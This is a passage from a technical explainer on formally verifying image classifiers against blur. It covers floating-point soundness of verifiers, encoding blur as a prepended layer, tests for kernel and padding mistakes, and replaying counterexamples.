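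None of the blur results above has this protection. Murray lists α,β-CROWN and NeuralSAT, which produced many of those results, among the verifiers that assume real arithmetic throughout. The new certifier has been tested only on fully connected networks. It covers Euclidean balls instead of blurs, but a row of overlapping balls could cover a blur segment. Rounding to whole levels moves a CIFAR-10 image by a distance of at most 0.109, so a ball of radius 0.141 has room for the rounding and for 0.032 of the segment on each side of its centre. If the full blur changes pixels by 0.1 (root mean square), about 86 balls are enough. All of them must pass, and each takes 6 to 14 milliseconds to check.

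Precomputing the convolutions also adds a small rounding error. For an 81-entry averaging kernel in single precision, the error is at most about 0.000005 of the brightness range, or a thousandth of a level. An interval for 8-bit rounding will also cover this error if the user makes it slightly wider than half a level.

The deployed network receives a finished image and never runs the prepended layer. Jia and Rinard point out that verifiers also merge layers to save time, which changes the arithmetic. A proof about the extended network may therefore not hold for the original, even if it accounts for floating-point rounding. Requiring the margin to exceed a small threshold instead of 0 gives some protection. The largest margin that Jia and Rinard's search overcame was 0.00032, but they stress that no threshold is a guarantee, because a network's scores can have any scale.

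### Checking an encoding

A flipped kernel or the wrong padding changes the image far more than floating-point rounding does, and a few tests can catch these mistakes. The basic test compares the prepended layer's output with a direct convolution at z = 0, 0.5 and 1, using a separate implementation so that the two don't share a bug. In single precision they should agree to about 0.00001. The layer must also return the original photograph at z = 0. The rotating-line kernel, as Duong and colleagues print it, would fail this second test.

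The values at z = 0 and z = 1 determine the layer, so the comparison at z = 0.5 tests whether the intended blur is affine in z. If the reference includes clipping or gamma correction, or if z is the width of a Gaussian, the layer's output will usually differ from the reference image at z = 0.5.

A uniform test image shows the padding and the sum of the kernel's entries. A single bright pixel, off-centre and in only one colour channel, shows the kernel's shape and any error in the order of pixels or channels. Detecting a flip also requires an asymmetric kernel, and the standard blur and sharpen kernels are symmetric.

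Users should also replay every counterexample. In the annual competition, Kaulen and colleagues discarded the outputs that the tools reported and recomputed them from the inputs with onnxruntime, a standard program for running networks. For a blur query the input is a strength z, so replaying it through the extended network checks the verifier but not the encoding. To check the encoding, the user has to blur the original file at that strength with the application's own code, save it, and run the original network on the result. If the network's output is now correct, the counterexample depends on one of the encoding's simplifications. Adding clipping, gamma correction and rounding to the encoding one at a time shows which.

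After a "verified" answer, the user can run the real image pipeline at a thousand strengths and look for a misclassification. If there is one, the encoding has a gap or there is a bug. The user can also compare the results of overlapping queries. If the verifier proves the property for strengths from 0 to 1 but reports a counterexample at 0.3 in a query from 0 to 0.4, at least one answer is wrong.
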